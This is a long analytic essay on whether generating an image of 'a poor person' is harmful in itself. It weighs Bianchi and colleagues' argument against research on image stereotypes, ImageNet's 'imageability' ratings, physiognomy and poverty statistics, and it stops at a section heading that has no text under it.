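# Is it harmful in itself to generate an image of "a poor person"? Race, class and what a picture can show

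## The claim that the request itself is harmful

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written request, called a prompt. Much of the research on them concerns stereotypes, widely held beliefs that tie a trait to a group of people. Researchers usually look at which faces a model produces for a given prompt, such as whether its doctors are nearly all men or its criminals nearly all dark-skinned. Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, argued that with some prompts the problem starts with the request itself, and gave "the face of a poor person" as their example. Taken literally, this means that no picture would be an acceptable answer to that prompt, whatever the skin color of the face, and that a varied set of faces wouldn't be acceptable either.

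The claim takes up two sentences of a long paper and is not developed. It still matters, because if it is true, the usual remedies for bias, such as balancing the training pictures or adding variety to the results, cannot help with prompts like this.

### From prompt to picture

Bianchi and colleagues worked mainly with Stable Diffusion, a model whose components are all open to inspection. Its developers trained it on captioned pictures from the web, with the captions in English, so it learned which sights tend to go with which words. Packt's *What are text-to-image models?* gives the usual outline of how a trained model makes a picture. A text encoder, which is a neural network, converts the prompt into a string of numbers that places it close to phrases of similar meaning. The model then starts from random noise, like the speckle on an untuned television, and removes a little at a time,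 with those numbers guiding each step, until a picture remains. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so one prompt can yield a hundred faces, none of them based on information about anyone's actual wealth.

A prompt leaves nearly all visual details unspecified. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that any description of reasonable length omits a great deal of visual information, such as where the light comes from, what the carpet looks like and even whether the people are clothed. "A poor person" gives no age, sex, skin colour, haircut or country. A novelist can leave these out, but a photorealistic image, like a photograph, has to show a person with some skin colour.

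George Berkeley objected to John Locke that no picture could stand for the general idea of a triangle because, as Sober (1976) explains, any picture of a triangle shows an equilateral, an isosceles or an irregular one. Robert Hopkins, in *Explaining Depiction*, treats this as a feature of pictures in general. A picture cannot show something simply as a table; it must show a more specific one, such as a three-legged table with a square top. Because every picture leaves some details unspecified, Hopkins requires only that whatever it shows be "reasonably determinate".

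How much detail that amounts to depends on the style. Lacey, in *iff illocutions*, reports an observation from the debate over mental images that an ordinary stick figure can leave open whether the person is male or female, clothed or unclothed. A photograph of a face can't leave open what the person's skin and hair look like or whether they have wrinkles, although it can leave open what shoes they are wearing.

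When a prompt leaves out details, the model fills them in from its training data. Hutchinson and colleagues expected models to fall back on the correlations they had learned. Stable Diffusion's developers conceded something similar in their notes on version 1-4, which DeepInfra's *stable diffusion v1 4* reproduces: "white and western cultures are often set as the default".

### What Bianchi and colleagues found

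Bianchi and colleagues used the same version, 1-4. They prompted it with "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten phrases, and generated 100 images for each. The phrases described a poor person, a thug, a terrorist, a person stealing, a person cleaning, and a person who was attractive, exotic, seductive, emotional or "illegal". None of the phrases mentions race, gender or nationality, and the researchers wanted to know whether such neutral-seeming words would still produce stereotypes.

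In the appendix to the 2022 preprint, Bianchi and colleagues report that they also tried other templates, such as "a photo of" the person, and saw similar results. They settled on faces because these came out clearer. This limits what the images can convey about poverty, because a close-up shows skin, hair, age, expression and perhaps a collar, but not the room, street or job that a wider shot could have included.

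For "a poor person" the model returned faces with dark skin and features that the paper describes as stereotypically associated with Blackness. "A thug" and "a person stealing" gave similar faces, "a terrorist" gave brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "an attractive person" gave faces close to what the paper calls the "White ideal" of pale skin, blue eyes or long straight hair. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan, 2025) reviews research on neighbouring versions of Stable Diffusion, which found that their faces frequently default to light skin. This makes the dark faces for "a poor person" more telling, because the word "poor" seems to have been enough to override that default.

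Bianchi and colleagues then tried to steer the model away from the pattern by asking for "a white poor person". Most of the faces still had darker skin, now with features such as blue eyes. Science News Explores' *AI image generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*, which draws on an interview with Kalluri, puts the share at "almost all". Bianchi and colleagues concluded that the model was "fundamentally unable to disentangle poverty from Blackness". This is a strong conclusion to draw from a few wordings and one model, but tests from the opposite direction are consistent with it. When they asked for an African man and his mansion, they again got a picture of poverty. When they asked for a wealthy African man and his house, the man now wore a suit but the house did not change.

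The authors counted faces by race only for occupations, where they had labour statistics for comparison. They took photographs of people who had identified themselves as white, Black or Asian, averaged each set in the numerical code that Stable Diffusion uses to relate words and images, and checked which average each generated face was closest to. By that measure, 99% of the "software developer" faces were white, while 56% of software developers in the United States identified as white. The authors give no such figures for the ten descriptors, so the paper doesn't establish a rate for "a poor person". The finding about that prompt is their own reading of the pictures. They printed a random ten of the hundred, which show a clear pattern, and they say they meant to present striking cases.

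The study also covered DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which had safeguards against stereotypes. It returned a range of skin tones for occupations, but for "an African man standing next to a house" it returned a simpler and more worn-down house than for an American man.

These results all date from 2022, and Stable Diffusion v1-4 is now a very old model. Some later systems work differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that does not use diffusion, the noise-removing method. Researchers continue to test whether current models still favour certain faces, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) covers Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. The claim that the request itself is harmful does not depend on those tests, because it is about the task and would apply even to a model that returned quite different faces. For the same reason,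 the dark faces generated in 2022 are not evidence for the claim.

### The argument step by step

Immediately after describing the faces, Bianchi and colleagues write that in some cases the task of turning a prompt into a picture "is harmful in and of itself". They call "the very notion of generating" the face of a poor person problematic because "race, class, and other social categories are not immutable". More broadly, they argue that generating pictures of characteristics which "are or are meant to be uncorrelated with visual attributes" requires "dangerous assumptions". The passage is the same in the preprint and the published version.

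A social category is a grouping of people, such as a race or a class, whose membership depends on social rules, history or circumstances. Scholars call such a category socially constructed when it exists because of how societies classify and treat people. Socially constructed categories are still real. Money is also socially constructed, and people go hungry without it. "Immutable" means unchangeable, as many people take race to be. That belief often rests on essentialism, the idea that the members of a category share an inner nature that makes them what they are. Representational harm is harm that a group suffers through the way others portray it, rather than through the loss of a job, a loan or a service.

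Bianchi and colleagues do not set their argument out in steps. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Poverty, like race, is a social category, and membership of such a category is not fixed for life.
2. So being poor is not something that a face shows.
3. A photograph-like picture of a face must nonetheless have a definite skin colour, age and so on.
4. So a model can answer the prompt only by assuming how poor people look.
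5. Assumptions about how the members of a social category look are dangerous.
6. So the request is harmful in itself, whichever face comes back.

The argument moves from "changeable" in step 1 to "not visible" in step 2, but the second does not follow from the first. Beards, suntans and pregnancies are changeable and visible, while a blood group lasts for life and can't be seen. Socially constructed traits can be visible too. A judge holds that status only because of the law, yet everyone in the courtroom can recognize her by her robe.

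Bianchi and colleagues say only that race and class are "not immutable", never that they are invisible. For this they cite Sen and Wasow (2016), *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*. That bundle includes skin colour, according to the summary Wasow quotes on his own website. Bianchi and colleagues come closest to a claim about visibility in the preprint's appendix, where they explain that nobody can assign a generated face its "true" race or gender, because these depend on the person, the observer and the context, "including many non-visual traits". "Many" allows for visual traits too, and their own account of the faces relies on those. It is also odd that race appears in the argument at all, since the prompt names only a class and race came in with the pictures.

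The broad reason comes closer to supporting the conclusion, because it is at least about visual attributes. But "are or are meant to be uncorrelated" covers two different claims. One is that no visible features are in fact more common among poor people than among others. That claim needs evidence about teeth, clothes, weathered skin and the make-up of the poor population in a particular country. *Draw an Ugly Person* (2025), which had to sort generated images by hand, describes determining wealth or class objectively from a single image as "difficult" rather than impossible, and codes hygiene and clothing for some insight into it.

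If the point is that poverty is *meant* to be uncorrelated with looks, the claim is a moral one, that people ought not to read class off a face and nobody should build a machine that helps them do it. That could be true even where a correlation exists. The same rule would apply at least as strongly to the prompts in *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), which tests generated faces with labels such as gay or straight and innocent or criminal. Among Bianchi and colleagues' ten phrases, it would presumably rule out "an illegal person", since immigration status depends on documents, but allow "an attractive person", since attractiveness depends on looks. They write only "in some cases" and do not say which phrases they mean.

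The other gap lies before step 6, where the argument moves from "rests on an assumption" to "harmful". Even if no face can show poverty, and any image made from the prompt must therefore include invented details, those details need not imply anything about poor people in general. An illustrator who gives a poor character green eyes has not assumed that poor people have green eyes, since she had to pick some color. "A poor person" is a request for a picture of one person, and poor people have every kind of face. The invented details become a claim about the group only when viewers are led to take the face as typical, either because the prompt seems to be a request for *the* face of poverty or because much the same face appears in a hundred results. Stable Diffusion's results fit the second description well, but the objection is then to the repeated results rather than to the request itself.

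"Dangerous" is also unclear here, because a danger is always a danger of something further. Bianchi and colleagues explain what they fear by citing psychological research in which repeated exposure to stereotypical images, real or fake, hardens social categories in people's minds, and in which stereotypes predict discrimination, hostility and the justification of violence. If that is the harm, it comes from people looking at pictures, and a picture that its maker deletes unseen does not cause it. Calling it representational harm does not justify the phrase "in and of itself" either, because a request does not portray anybody before a picture exists.

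Two passages hint at a harm that would occur even if nobody saw the image. The preprint's appendix says that imposing racial and gender categories on people from outside has historically served to "strip their agency and justify subordination". Loss of agency might count as a wrong in its own right, but a generated face belongs to no real person who could lose agency, so the wrong would have to be done to poor people as a group. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation*, the policy brief that Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues published in November 2023, omits the passage about the request but says that its findings matter "inherently" as well as for their psychological effects. That remark is about the stereotyped pictures, and the brief gives no argument for it.

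### Three rival views

If the request itself is harmful, matching the generated faces to the age, sex and skin colour of the people who live in poverty in a given country would not improve anything important.

Some people think the fault lies in who gets pictured, and they would consider the problem mostly solved if that were corrected. Audits such as *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reflect this view by comparing the racial make-up of generated faces with public demographic data. Others consider the request incomplete because the model has to "fill in the blanks", as *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) puts it. Their remedy is a fuller prompt or a wider spread of pictures. A third view, long held by documentary photographers, is that poverty can and should be shown, because keeping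 poor people out of pictures also harms them.

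## The view that some categories cannot be pictured at all

Bianchi and colleagues' claim about "the face of a poor person" is easier to defend if it rests on what pictures can show and leaves aside whether race and class are fixed for life. Many true descriptions of people carry no information about how those people look. A picture made to match such a description has to get the person's appearance from somewhere else, and for "a poor person" the most likely source is a stereotype. Computer scientists met this problem years before text-to-image models became popular, when they tried to collect photographs for nearly every English noun for a kind of person.

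### Sorting 2,832 kinds of people

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2009 to train programs to recognise what a picture contains. Its makers took the labels from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. They entered each noun into image search engines and paid online workers to confirm that the results matched. They ended up with 2,832 categories of people, including bridegrooms, epidemiologists and policyholders.

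Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed all of these categories in two rounds. In the first, twelve graduate students looked only at the words and marked 1,593 labels as unsafe. The Art Newspaper (2019) reported that 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning they could offend depending on how someone used them. The students were instructed to count a label as sensitive if it had negative connotations, the kind of label they would not like to have themselves. "Orphan" was one of the labels they marked as sensitive.

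In the second round, Yang and colleagues assessed which of the remaining 1,239 categories a photograph could show. They defined a category's "imageability" as how well a picture alone can convey the word's meaning. As a proxy, they used a measure from the psychology of language, how easily a word brings an image to mind. Online workers read each category with its definition and rated it from 1 ("very hard") to 5 ("very easy"). The instructions gave "swimmer" as an example of a very easy word, "liar" as a very hard one and "professor" as one in between. To screen out careless workers, they included 20 categories with obvious answers, such as "nurse" (5) and "agnostic" (1), and discarded the ratings of anyone whose answers were too far off. They collected ratings for each category until three new ones in a row were close to the earlier average, which took about nine ratings per category.

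The median score was 2.60. After looking through the results, Yang and colleagues recommended a cut-off of 4, and only 158 categories reached it.

| Category | Average score | Reached the cut-off of 4? |
|---|---|---|
| Bridegroom | 5.0 | Yes |
| Daughter | 5.0 | Yes |
| Rock star | 4.86 | Yes |
| Beekeeper | 4.6 | Yes |
| Cashier | 4.20 | Yes |
| Bookworm | 3.77 | No |
| Peasant | 3.36 | No |
| Job candidate | 2.64 | No |
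| Cotter (a peasant in the Scottish Highlands) | 1.70 | No |
| Hobbyist | 1.20 | No |

WordNet defines "poor person" by a lack of possessions. Yang and colleagues don't mention the entry in their paper, so their decision on it is uncertain. They could easily have removed it in the first round, since few people would like a stranger to label them poor, and in that case nobody rated its imageability. If it reached the second round, the closest comparison in the paper is "peasant", which failed the imageability test.

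Even a high score wouldn't have settled whether a picture can show that someone is poor. "Daughter" scored 5.0, the maximum, although the researchers noticed that nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other woman or girl. They suspected that the raters were thinking of their own daughters. A strong stereotype can also make a word easy to picture. "Bridegroom" also scored 5.0, and Yang and colleagues describe the imagery behind that score as highly culturally biased. A 4.5 for "poor person" might likewise have reflected only how firmly the raters held the stereotype.

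### Where the pictures come from when there is nothing to show

ImageNet contained hundreds of thousands of photographs for categories that scored below 4. Yang and colleagues' main explanation is that search engines return the most distinctive pictures for a word, even if the category has no particular look. Often nobody can tell from a photograph that a person is Bahamian, but a search for Bahamians brings up people in traditional costume. A search for beekeepers brings up people surrounded by bees, though they are still beekeepers when they are elsewhere. Stock photography makes the problem worse, because agencies supply pictures that fit the stereotype.

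The people who caption the web pictures used to train text-to-image models are probably selective in the same way. Someone who photographs a woman at a bus stop is unlikely to write "poor" in the caption unless her poverty is the reason for the picture. Pictures captioned "poor" will then over-represent people whose poverty is unusually visible, or who already matched the photographer's idea of it.

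Yang and colleagues also trained an image classifier on 143 categories with at least 1,000 photographs each, then had it name the category of photographs it had not seen. It was right 63.8% of the time for categories that had reached the cut-off and 53.0% of the time for those that had not. Random guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time. Some of the categories below the cut-off do have visible features, which accounts for part of that success. But the classifier also scored 89% on "ancient", a category below the cut-off meaning a person who lived in ancient times. The search engines had mostly returned pictures of ancient artefacts, some without any people, and the classifier had learned to recognise the artefacts.

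An image model can therefore learn a definite, consistent look for a kind of person nobody has ever photographed. If it produces much the same face a hundred times for "a poor person", that isn't evidence that poor people look like that.

### Labels that a face cannot carry

In *Excavating AI*, an essay that appeared in the same month as Yang and colleagues' work, Crawford and Paglen described ImageNet photographs of a child in sunglasses labelled "failure" and a woman asleep in an aeroplane seat labelled "snob". Some categories, including "debtor", concerned money. They objected to the theory behind such labels, which is that the members of each category share a visible essence and that a program can find it by comparing enough pictures. They pointed out that ImageNet had separate categories for assistant and associate professors, although a promotion does not change a person's face.

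The example of the professors supports Bianchi and colleagues' conclusion better than the word "immutable" does, because a professor's rank can change while her appearance stays the same. Poverty is often like this, because it depends on how a person's resources compare with what they need or with what other people have. A cleaner whose rent goes up in March may be poor in April and look the same. If two people can look exactly alike while only one of them is poor, then appearance alone does not make a face a poor person's face.

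Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, make a similar point about the 158 categories that survived, which were the ones raters found easiest to picture. These still included "stranger", "junior" and "acquaintance", which describe a relation to somebody or something outside the picture. "A stranger to whom?" they ask. They consider it a category error to think that a picture can reveal who somebody essentially is, and they call labelling people this way "automated essentialism". They also found stereotypes in the surviving categories. "Rapper" contained only pictures of Black men, and "legal representative" only men in business suits.

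Clothes and surroundings are limited evidence that a person in a picture is poor. Crawford and Paglen describe an ImageNet photograph, labelled "toy", of a dark-skinned toddler in torn, dirty clothes holding a sooty doll. The photograph has no context, and the child's appearance could be explained by a fire, a costume for a film or a long day outdoors, though many viewers would take it for a picture of poverty.

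By itself, though, this argument would also rule out harmless requests. Two people can look exactly alike when only one is an epidemiologist, and "epidemiologist" failed the imageability test, but hardly anyone would call it harmful to ask for a picture of one. "Policyholder" failed too, and insurance brochures are full of pictures of policyholders. An invented look matters only when it comes from a stereotype that hurts the people in the category. The case against "a poor person" therefore needs both of the concerns that Yang and colleagues tested separately: that a photograph cannot reliably show the category, and that people would mind the label.

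### Physiognomy in reverse

Physiognomy is the practice of reading people's character or station from their faces. Scientists abandoned it long ago, but critics see it returning in software. In *Physiognomy's New Clothes* (2017), Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Todorov attacked a study claiming that a program could tell convicted criminals from other men by their identity photographs. In the study's printed examples, the criminals frowned and the other men seemed to smile faintly, so the program could have been responding to their expressions. In *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Stark and Hutson extended the criticism to software that infers people's character, abilities or prospects from their bodies, and argued for legal limits on it.

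All of this software assigns categories to faces, whereas a text-to-image model produces a face from a category, so the criticism may not apply to it. One reason to think it does is that physiognomists made pictures as well as reading them. Crawford and Paglen recall that Francis Galton and Cesare Lombroso produced composite images of criminals. Galton exposed several men's photographs onto one plate, hoping that a typical criminal face would emerge. He reported that the composites looked better than the individual men and that the villainous features had vanished.

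Drawing a face that looks poor relies on the same beliefs about which features go with poverty as judging from a face that someone is poor. If those beliefs are false or unjust when used to judge a face, they are also false or unjust when used to draw one.

Recent models seem to work from such a set of connections. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium, using prompts such as "Front photo of a trustworthy Black woman". They varied the race, the sex and the adjective, which came from a list of ten in opposed pairs such as intelligent and unintelligent. They cropped every picture to the face so that clothes and backgrounds could not influence the result, then converted the faces into numerical codes to measure how close each set was to the "attractive" and "unattractive" faces. For nearly every combination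 of race and sex, the intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy faces were closer to the attractive ones, and their opposites were closer to the unattractive ones. The favourable words also tended to produce younger faces.

Happiness shows in a face, so that part of the result is less surprising. Intelligence and trustworthiness are clearer cases, because a front view of a stranger gives little or no reliable information about either. Doh and colleagues did not ask people to rate the faces for beauty. They measured only how close the model's own versions of the adjectives were to one another. That is the relevant measure here because the question is whether a word for an invisible quality changes the face, and they found that it did.

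A defender of Bianchi and colleagues can turn this into a dilemma. If the word "poor" makes no difference to the faces that a model returns, the prompt might as well have been "a person", and the request has not been met. If the word does make a difference, the images imply that poor people have a particular look. On this reasoning, the only harmless response to the prompt is one that fails to answer it, which comes close to the claim that the request is at fault.

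The dilemma leaves out some possibilities. The word "poor" could change a coat or a room and leave the face alone. It could also change the mix of people across many pictures, with more children or more old women if those groups are in fact poorer, without giving them any features in common. Neither response treats poverty as a trait of the face, but the first needs a frame wide enough to include a coat, and the second needs many pictures. The dilemma is therefore much harder to escape when the prompt is "the face of a poor person" and the result is a single close-up.

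### When a picture answers a phrase

Hutchinson and colleagues describe how an inoffensive prompt and an inoffensive picture can be offensive together, even without a false theory of faces. A portrait of a Black woman is inoffensive, and so is the phrase "an angry person", but a model that produces that portrait in response to that phrase may repeat the stereotype of the angry Black woman. They raise this as a problem for safety filters, since a filter that checks the prompt and the picture separately will find nothing wrong with either.

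ImageNet's labels worked in much the same way. One photograph showed a man eating a sandwich, and only its label, "selfish person", was insulting. Hutchinson and colleagues borrow the term "anchorage" from the literary theorist Roland Barthes to describe how text steers a viewer towards one interpretation of a picture. Someone who has just typed "a poor person" sees a poor face in the resulting image, while a friend who comes across it without the prompt just sees a face.

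Museum staff who write about pictures distinguish descriptions from captions, as Hutchinson and colleagues explain. A description covers what is visible, such as a woman sitting and looking towards the viewer. A caption adds facts that nobody could see, such as where and when she was born. An artist can draw from the description, but not from "born in Chicago in 1964". The builders of text-to-image models have mostly ignored this difference, so the models treat every prompt as something to draw. The case against Bianchi and colleagues' example may be clearest in these terms. "A poor person" is a caption, a fact to print under a photograph of someone whose circumstances are known, but the model has to treat it as a description.

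The pairing point supports a narrower conclusion than theirs, though. It explains why a dark face in response to "a poor person" can offend when the same face in response to "a person" would not, but it gives no reason to think that every face would offend. A picture of a pale, middle-aged man with glasses, for example, would not repeat a familiar stereotype about race and poverty. To condemn that picture as well, one would have to object to presenting anybody's face as a poor person's, and that objection is easiest to understand when the face belongs to a real person.

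### Rules about reading faces

Some companies and lawmakers have accepted that software should not sort people into certain categories by their looks. In February 2020 Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service, which labels pictures, would label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman" because, it said, nobody can infer a person's gender from appearance. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that categorise individuals by their biometric data, such as facial measurements, to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

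These rules have different grounds. Google's reason concerns what a picture can show, so it is closer to Bianchi and colleagues' argument, but it is also open to dispute. Yang and colleagues reviewed the characteristics that American discrimination law protects and judged that a photograph could show three of them: skin colour, age and perceived gender. The European ban applies however accurate the inference is. A system that identified trade unionists correctly would be at least as dangerous to them as one that guessed. The European list does not include poverty or social class.

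An obvious objection to applying these rules to image generation is that they protect real people. When a program labels a passer-by as a Muslim or a debtor, that person may be followed, refused a loan or insulted, and she had no say in being labelled. A generated face belongs to nobody, so there is no true income for the picture to misstate and no one who can complain that the label is wrong. Much of the criticism of ImageNet also depends on the people in it being real. Yang and colleagues recorded the skin colour, age and apparent gender of people in 13,900 photographs, then decided not to release the results, partly because a mistake could distress the person pictured. Luccioni and Crawford object that nobody in ImageNet had agreed to be there.

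The usual reply is that the category has real members even if the face belongs to no one. A cartoon of a greedy Jewish banker can insult Jews without resembling any actual banker. Similarly, a picture that presents dark skin as the look of poverty misrepresents millions of people, including many who are dark-skinned and well off. Doh and colleagues suggest that synthetic faces could also affect real people if developers use them to train other programs, which could then apply the invented look to actual faces. They don't test this possibility.

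The reply works well against stereotyped pictures, as the cartoon suggests. But the cartoon insults people because of what it shows, and a respectful drawing of a Jewish banker does not. So the reply gives a reason to object to some of the faces that a model might return for "a poor person", but not to all of them. The rules on reading faces can stop a program from applying any label to people because there is somebody whom the label would affect. Without such a person, a ban on every possible picture has to rest on what viewers learn from the pictures, or on a wrong that requires no victim in the picture. Both are separate matters from whether poverty has a look.

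### Which prompts the argument covers

One way to apply the argument is to imagine showing the finished picture to somebody who has not seen the prompt and asking whether the prompt's words are true of it. Yang and colleagues had a similar test in mind when they asked whether anyone could tell from a photograph that a person was a philanthropist.

"A person sleeping rough" is easy to picture because the words describe a situation, which an image of someone in a sleeping bag in a doorway can show. This requires no assumptions about the person's features, and the sleeping bag could even hide their face. A model might still give all its rough sleepers the same skin colour, but that would be a fault in its pictures, which a better model could correct.

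"A nurse" can be pictured because hospitals conventionally give nurses uniforms so that other people can recognise them. Yang and colleagues treated "nurse" as so easy to picture that they used it to check their raters. A nurse on her day off looks like anyone else, and an actor can wear the uniform, but a viewer who sees scrubs and a hospital ward has good grounds for guessing that the person is a nurse. A picture of "the face of a nurse" leaves out the uniform, so the model can rely only on its associations between nurses and a particular age, sex and skin colour.

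One of the phrases that Bianchi and colleagues tested, "an illegal person", cannot be pictured at all, because a person's immigration status can change overnight when a visa expires. A border fence in the background would show only where somebody was standing. The phrase also fails Yang and colleagues' first test, because many people find it insulting to call a person illegal, whatever picture comes with it. The argument that some categories cannot be pictured is strongest for this phrase, which would have been a better example than the one Bianchi and colleagues chose.

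"A poor person" falls between these cases, and a good deal depends on how much of the scene the picture shows. A wide picture can include a bare room, worn-out shoes or a queue at a food bank. These are evidence of poverty, though not proof, much as scrubs are evidence that someone is a nurse. The close-ups that Bianchi and colleagues asked for leave out nearly all such evidence. For those prompts, the argument holds unless poverty leaves marks on the face.

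## The view that the fault lies in who gets pictured

Many auditors and developers of text-to-image models think an image of "a poor person" can show any kind of face, because poor people have every kind of face. They see a fault only if the same kind keeps coming back. Similarly, a newspaper story about heating bills may carry a photograph of one pensioner who struggles to pay hers. Her face doesn't have to show that she is short of money, and few readers would conclude that poor people in general look like her. On this view, Bianchi and colleagues were right to object to the dark-skinned faces that Stable Diffusion returned in 2022, but wrong to object to the prompt.

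Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* applies this standard to a more flattering prompt. If people repeatedly ask a system for "a successful person", the pictures should together show a diverse set of people. The 20 pictures DALL·E produced for that prompt did not. The standard applies to the collection, since one picture of one person cannot be diverse.

Defenders of the view can also answer the charge that a model must assume how poor people look. An imaginary program that picked a poor person at random from a complete register and drew that person's face would not need to assume anything about how poor people look. Over many requests, its pictures would show the variety among them. No such register exists, and text-to-image models do not work this way, but auditors can compare a real model with the imaginary program.

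### What recent audits found

The closest recent test of wealth and skin colour is *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026), a student workshop paper from a computational linguistics conference. The researchers took 210 occupations, mostly from an international list, and gave some local names, such as "boda boda driver" for a chauffeur. For each occupation, they asked for realistic portraits, suitable for a government identity card, of someone "from a high income family" and someone "from a low income family". They also tried a stricter version of each prompt, specifying a neutral expression, a plain background and no makeup. Three commercial generators produced 2,515 usable portraits.

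A separate AI model, GPT-5 mini, rated each face on the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten shades from lightest to darkest. Maurya and colleagues chose this model because its ratings of photographs of real people were closer to the reference ratings than those of two other models or any of 60 volunteers. The researchers counted the five lightest shades as light.

| Generator | Light faces, high-income family | Light faces, low-income family |
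|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 100.0% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 91.4% | 65.0% |
| All three | 96.4% | 69.4% |

The same occupations appear in both columns, so the income wording probably caused the difference. The stricter prompts raised the share of light faces for low-income families from 63.0% to 75.9%, but a large gap remained. Most of the low-income faces were still light, which is very different from the results for "a poor person" in 2022.

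The wording may explain part of that change. A surgeon from a low-income family is not poor, so these prompts test the association between skin colour and family background, and the occupation also affects the picture. The gap alone does not show that the generators distort anything, because in a country where darker-skinned people are poorer on average, the imaginary program that draws poor people at random would also produce a gap. Maurya and colleagues do not compare their portraits with any real population, and they say that they do not define an ideal mix.

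A test with a prompt closer to "a poor person" gave a starker result. In *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones*, Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan took a list of 93 stigmatised identities from health research, including "working class or poor", "homeless", "illiteracy" and many illnesses. They generated 50 pictures for each identity with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion, always asking for a front-facing photo in daylight against a neutral background. A program then found the skin in each picture and measured its lightness from 0 (black) to 100 (white), with 60 as the boundary between light and dark.

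For "working class or poor", the average lightness was 61 in version 1.5, 53 in version 2.1 and 38 in XL, the larger and newer version. XL averaged 58 for a person with no stigma mentioned and 33 for a person described as Black or African American. Its faces of poor people were therefore much closer in skin tone to its faces of Black people than to its unlabelled faces. The gap between poor and unlabelled faces grew from about 6 points in version 1.5 to about 20 in XL, although users preferred XL's pictures.

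Fifty pictures for one phrase is a small sample, and a dimly lit picture lowers the measured lightness of everyone in it. Wilson and colleagues asked for daylight to reduce this effect, but they acknowledge that Stable Diffusion could still light some identities differently. A model that associates poverty with dim rooms might darken a face without changing the race that viewers would see in it.

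*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025), by contrast, reports no significant racial bias for positive and negative attributes, including "poor", in Stable Diffusion 1.5 or in Flux-1, another open model, though it reports striking gender bias. The result for version 1.5 is hard to reconcile with what Bianchi and colleagues saw in version 1.4. One possible reason is that the paper discusses "poor" together with other negative words such as "ignorant", and averaging over many words can hide a pattern specific to one.

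The most recent evidence covers stereotypes in general. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four models in September 2026, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2. They wrote 1,831 scenes that leave some attribute open, such as the sex of a furniture mover, and had an AI model score each picture from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extreme). All four generators averaged above 3, and GPT Image 2 scored highest, at 3.49, although it followed the prompts almost perfectly. These averages do not describe prompts in general, because the researchers kept only scenes that had already produced stereotyped pictures in one of the four, Qwen-Image. They do show that the newest commercial models share many of the same defaults. *BiasIG* (2026), a test of eight open models, found that all but the oldest showed a fairly even balance of men and women, while racial diversity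 remained poor.

### A hundred pictures of a poor person

If the fault lies in the mix of faces, a different mix should be better. Bianchi and colleagues generated 100 faces for "a poor person" in 2022, so the US Census Bureau's official poverty figures for that year are a natural comparison. The overall poverty rate was 11.5%, or about 38 million people.

| Group | Share of US population | Poverty rate | Faces out of 100 |
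|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 59% | 8.6% | 44 |
| Hispanic, of any race | 19% | 16.9% | 28 |
| Black | 14% | 17.1% | 20 |
| Asian | 7% | 8.6% | 5 |

The figures are rounded, the groups overlap slightly, and the few remaining faces would belong to smaller groups. A group's share of the poor is its share of the population times its poverty rate, divided by the overall poverty rate. For non-Hispanic white people, that is 59% × 8.6 ÷ 11.5, or 44%.

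The last two columns are easy to confuse. A Black American was about twice as likely to be poor as a white American, yet there were more than twice as many poor white Americans as poor Black Americans, because the white population is much larger. The poverty rate measures how likely a Black person is to be poor, while the mix of pictures depends on how likely a poor person is to be Black. Native Americans had the highest poverty rate, about 25%, but would appear in only about three of the hundred pictures. Someone who has heard, correctly, that Black Americans are disproportionately poor may wrongly infer that most poor Americans are Black.

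By this standard, a set of almost entirely Black faces is badly wrong, but it is much less so if the pictures are meant to represent the world's poor. The World Bank estimated that in 2024 sub-Saharan Africa had 16% of the world's people but 67% of those in extreme poverty, which it then defined as living on less than $2.15 a day. About 67 of the 100 pictures would therefore show people from sub-Saharan Africa, most of them with dark skin, and many of the others would show people from South Asia. The World Bank counts people by country rather than by race, so a more exact racial mix is not available. Even so, Stable Diffusion's dark faces seem much closer to the makeup of the world's poor than to that of America's.

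The choice of poverty line also affects who would be pictured. The World Bank also reported that about 44% of humanity lived on less than $6.85 a day. Sub-Saharan Africa has 16% of the world's people, so even if everyone there fell below that line, the region would account for only 36 of the 100 pictures. Asia would account for many more.

Equal shares would avoid choosing a country or a poverty line, but the size of each share depends on how many groups are listed. Bianchi and colleagues used three racial categories for occupations (white, Black and Asian), which would give each group about 33 of 100 pictures. The four groups in the table would get 25 each, which is five times the Asian share of the American poor and little more than half the white share.

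A prompt that names no country gives no reason to prefer one of these mixes. Bianchi and colleagues compared occupations with American labour statistics because Stable Diffusion's original training data was put together in the United States. That makes sense for testing whether the model exaggerates American patterns, but a schoolteacher in Nairobi has little reason to want 44 white faces. Anyone who says the mix is the problem is therefore also taking a position on whose poverty the pictures should represent.

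None of the mixes settles what one user should get, either. Someone who asks once sees one face and never sees the other 99. The imaginary program would give an American user a Black face one time in five, and a user who got one could not tell whether it came from a fair draw or from a model that produces only Black faces.

### Two attempts to correct the mix

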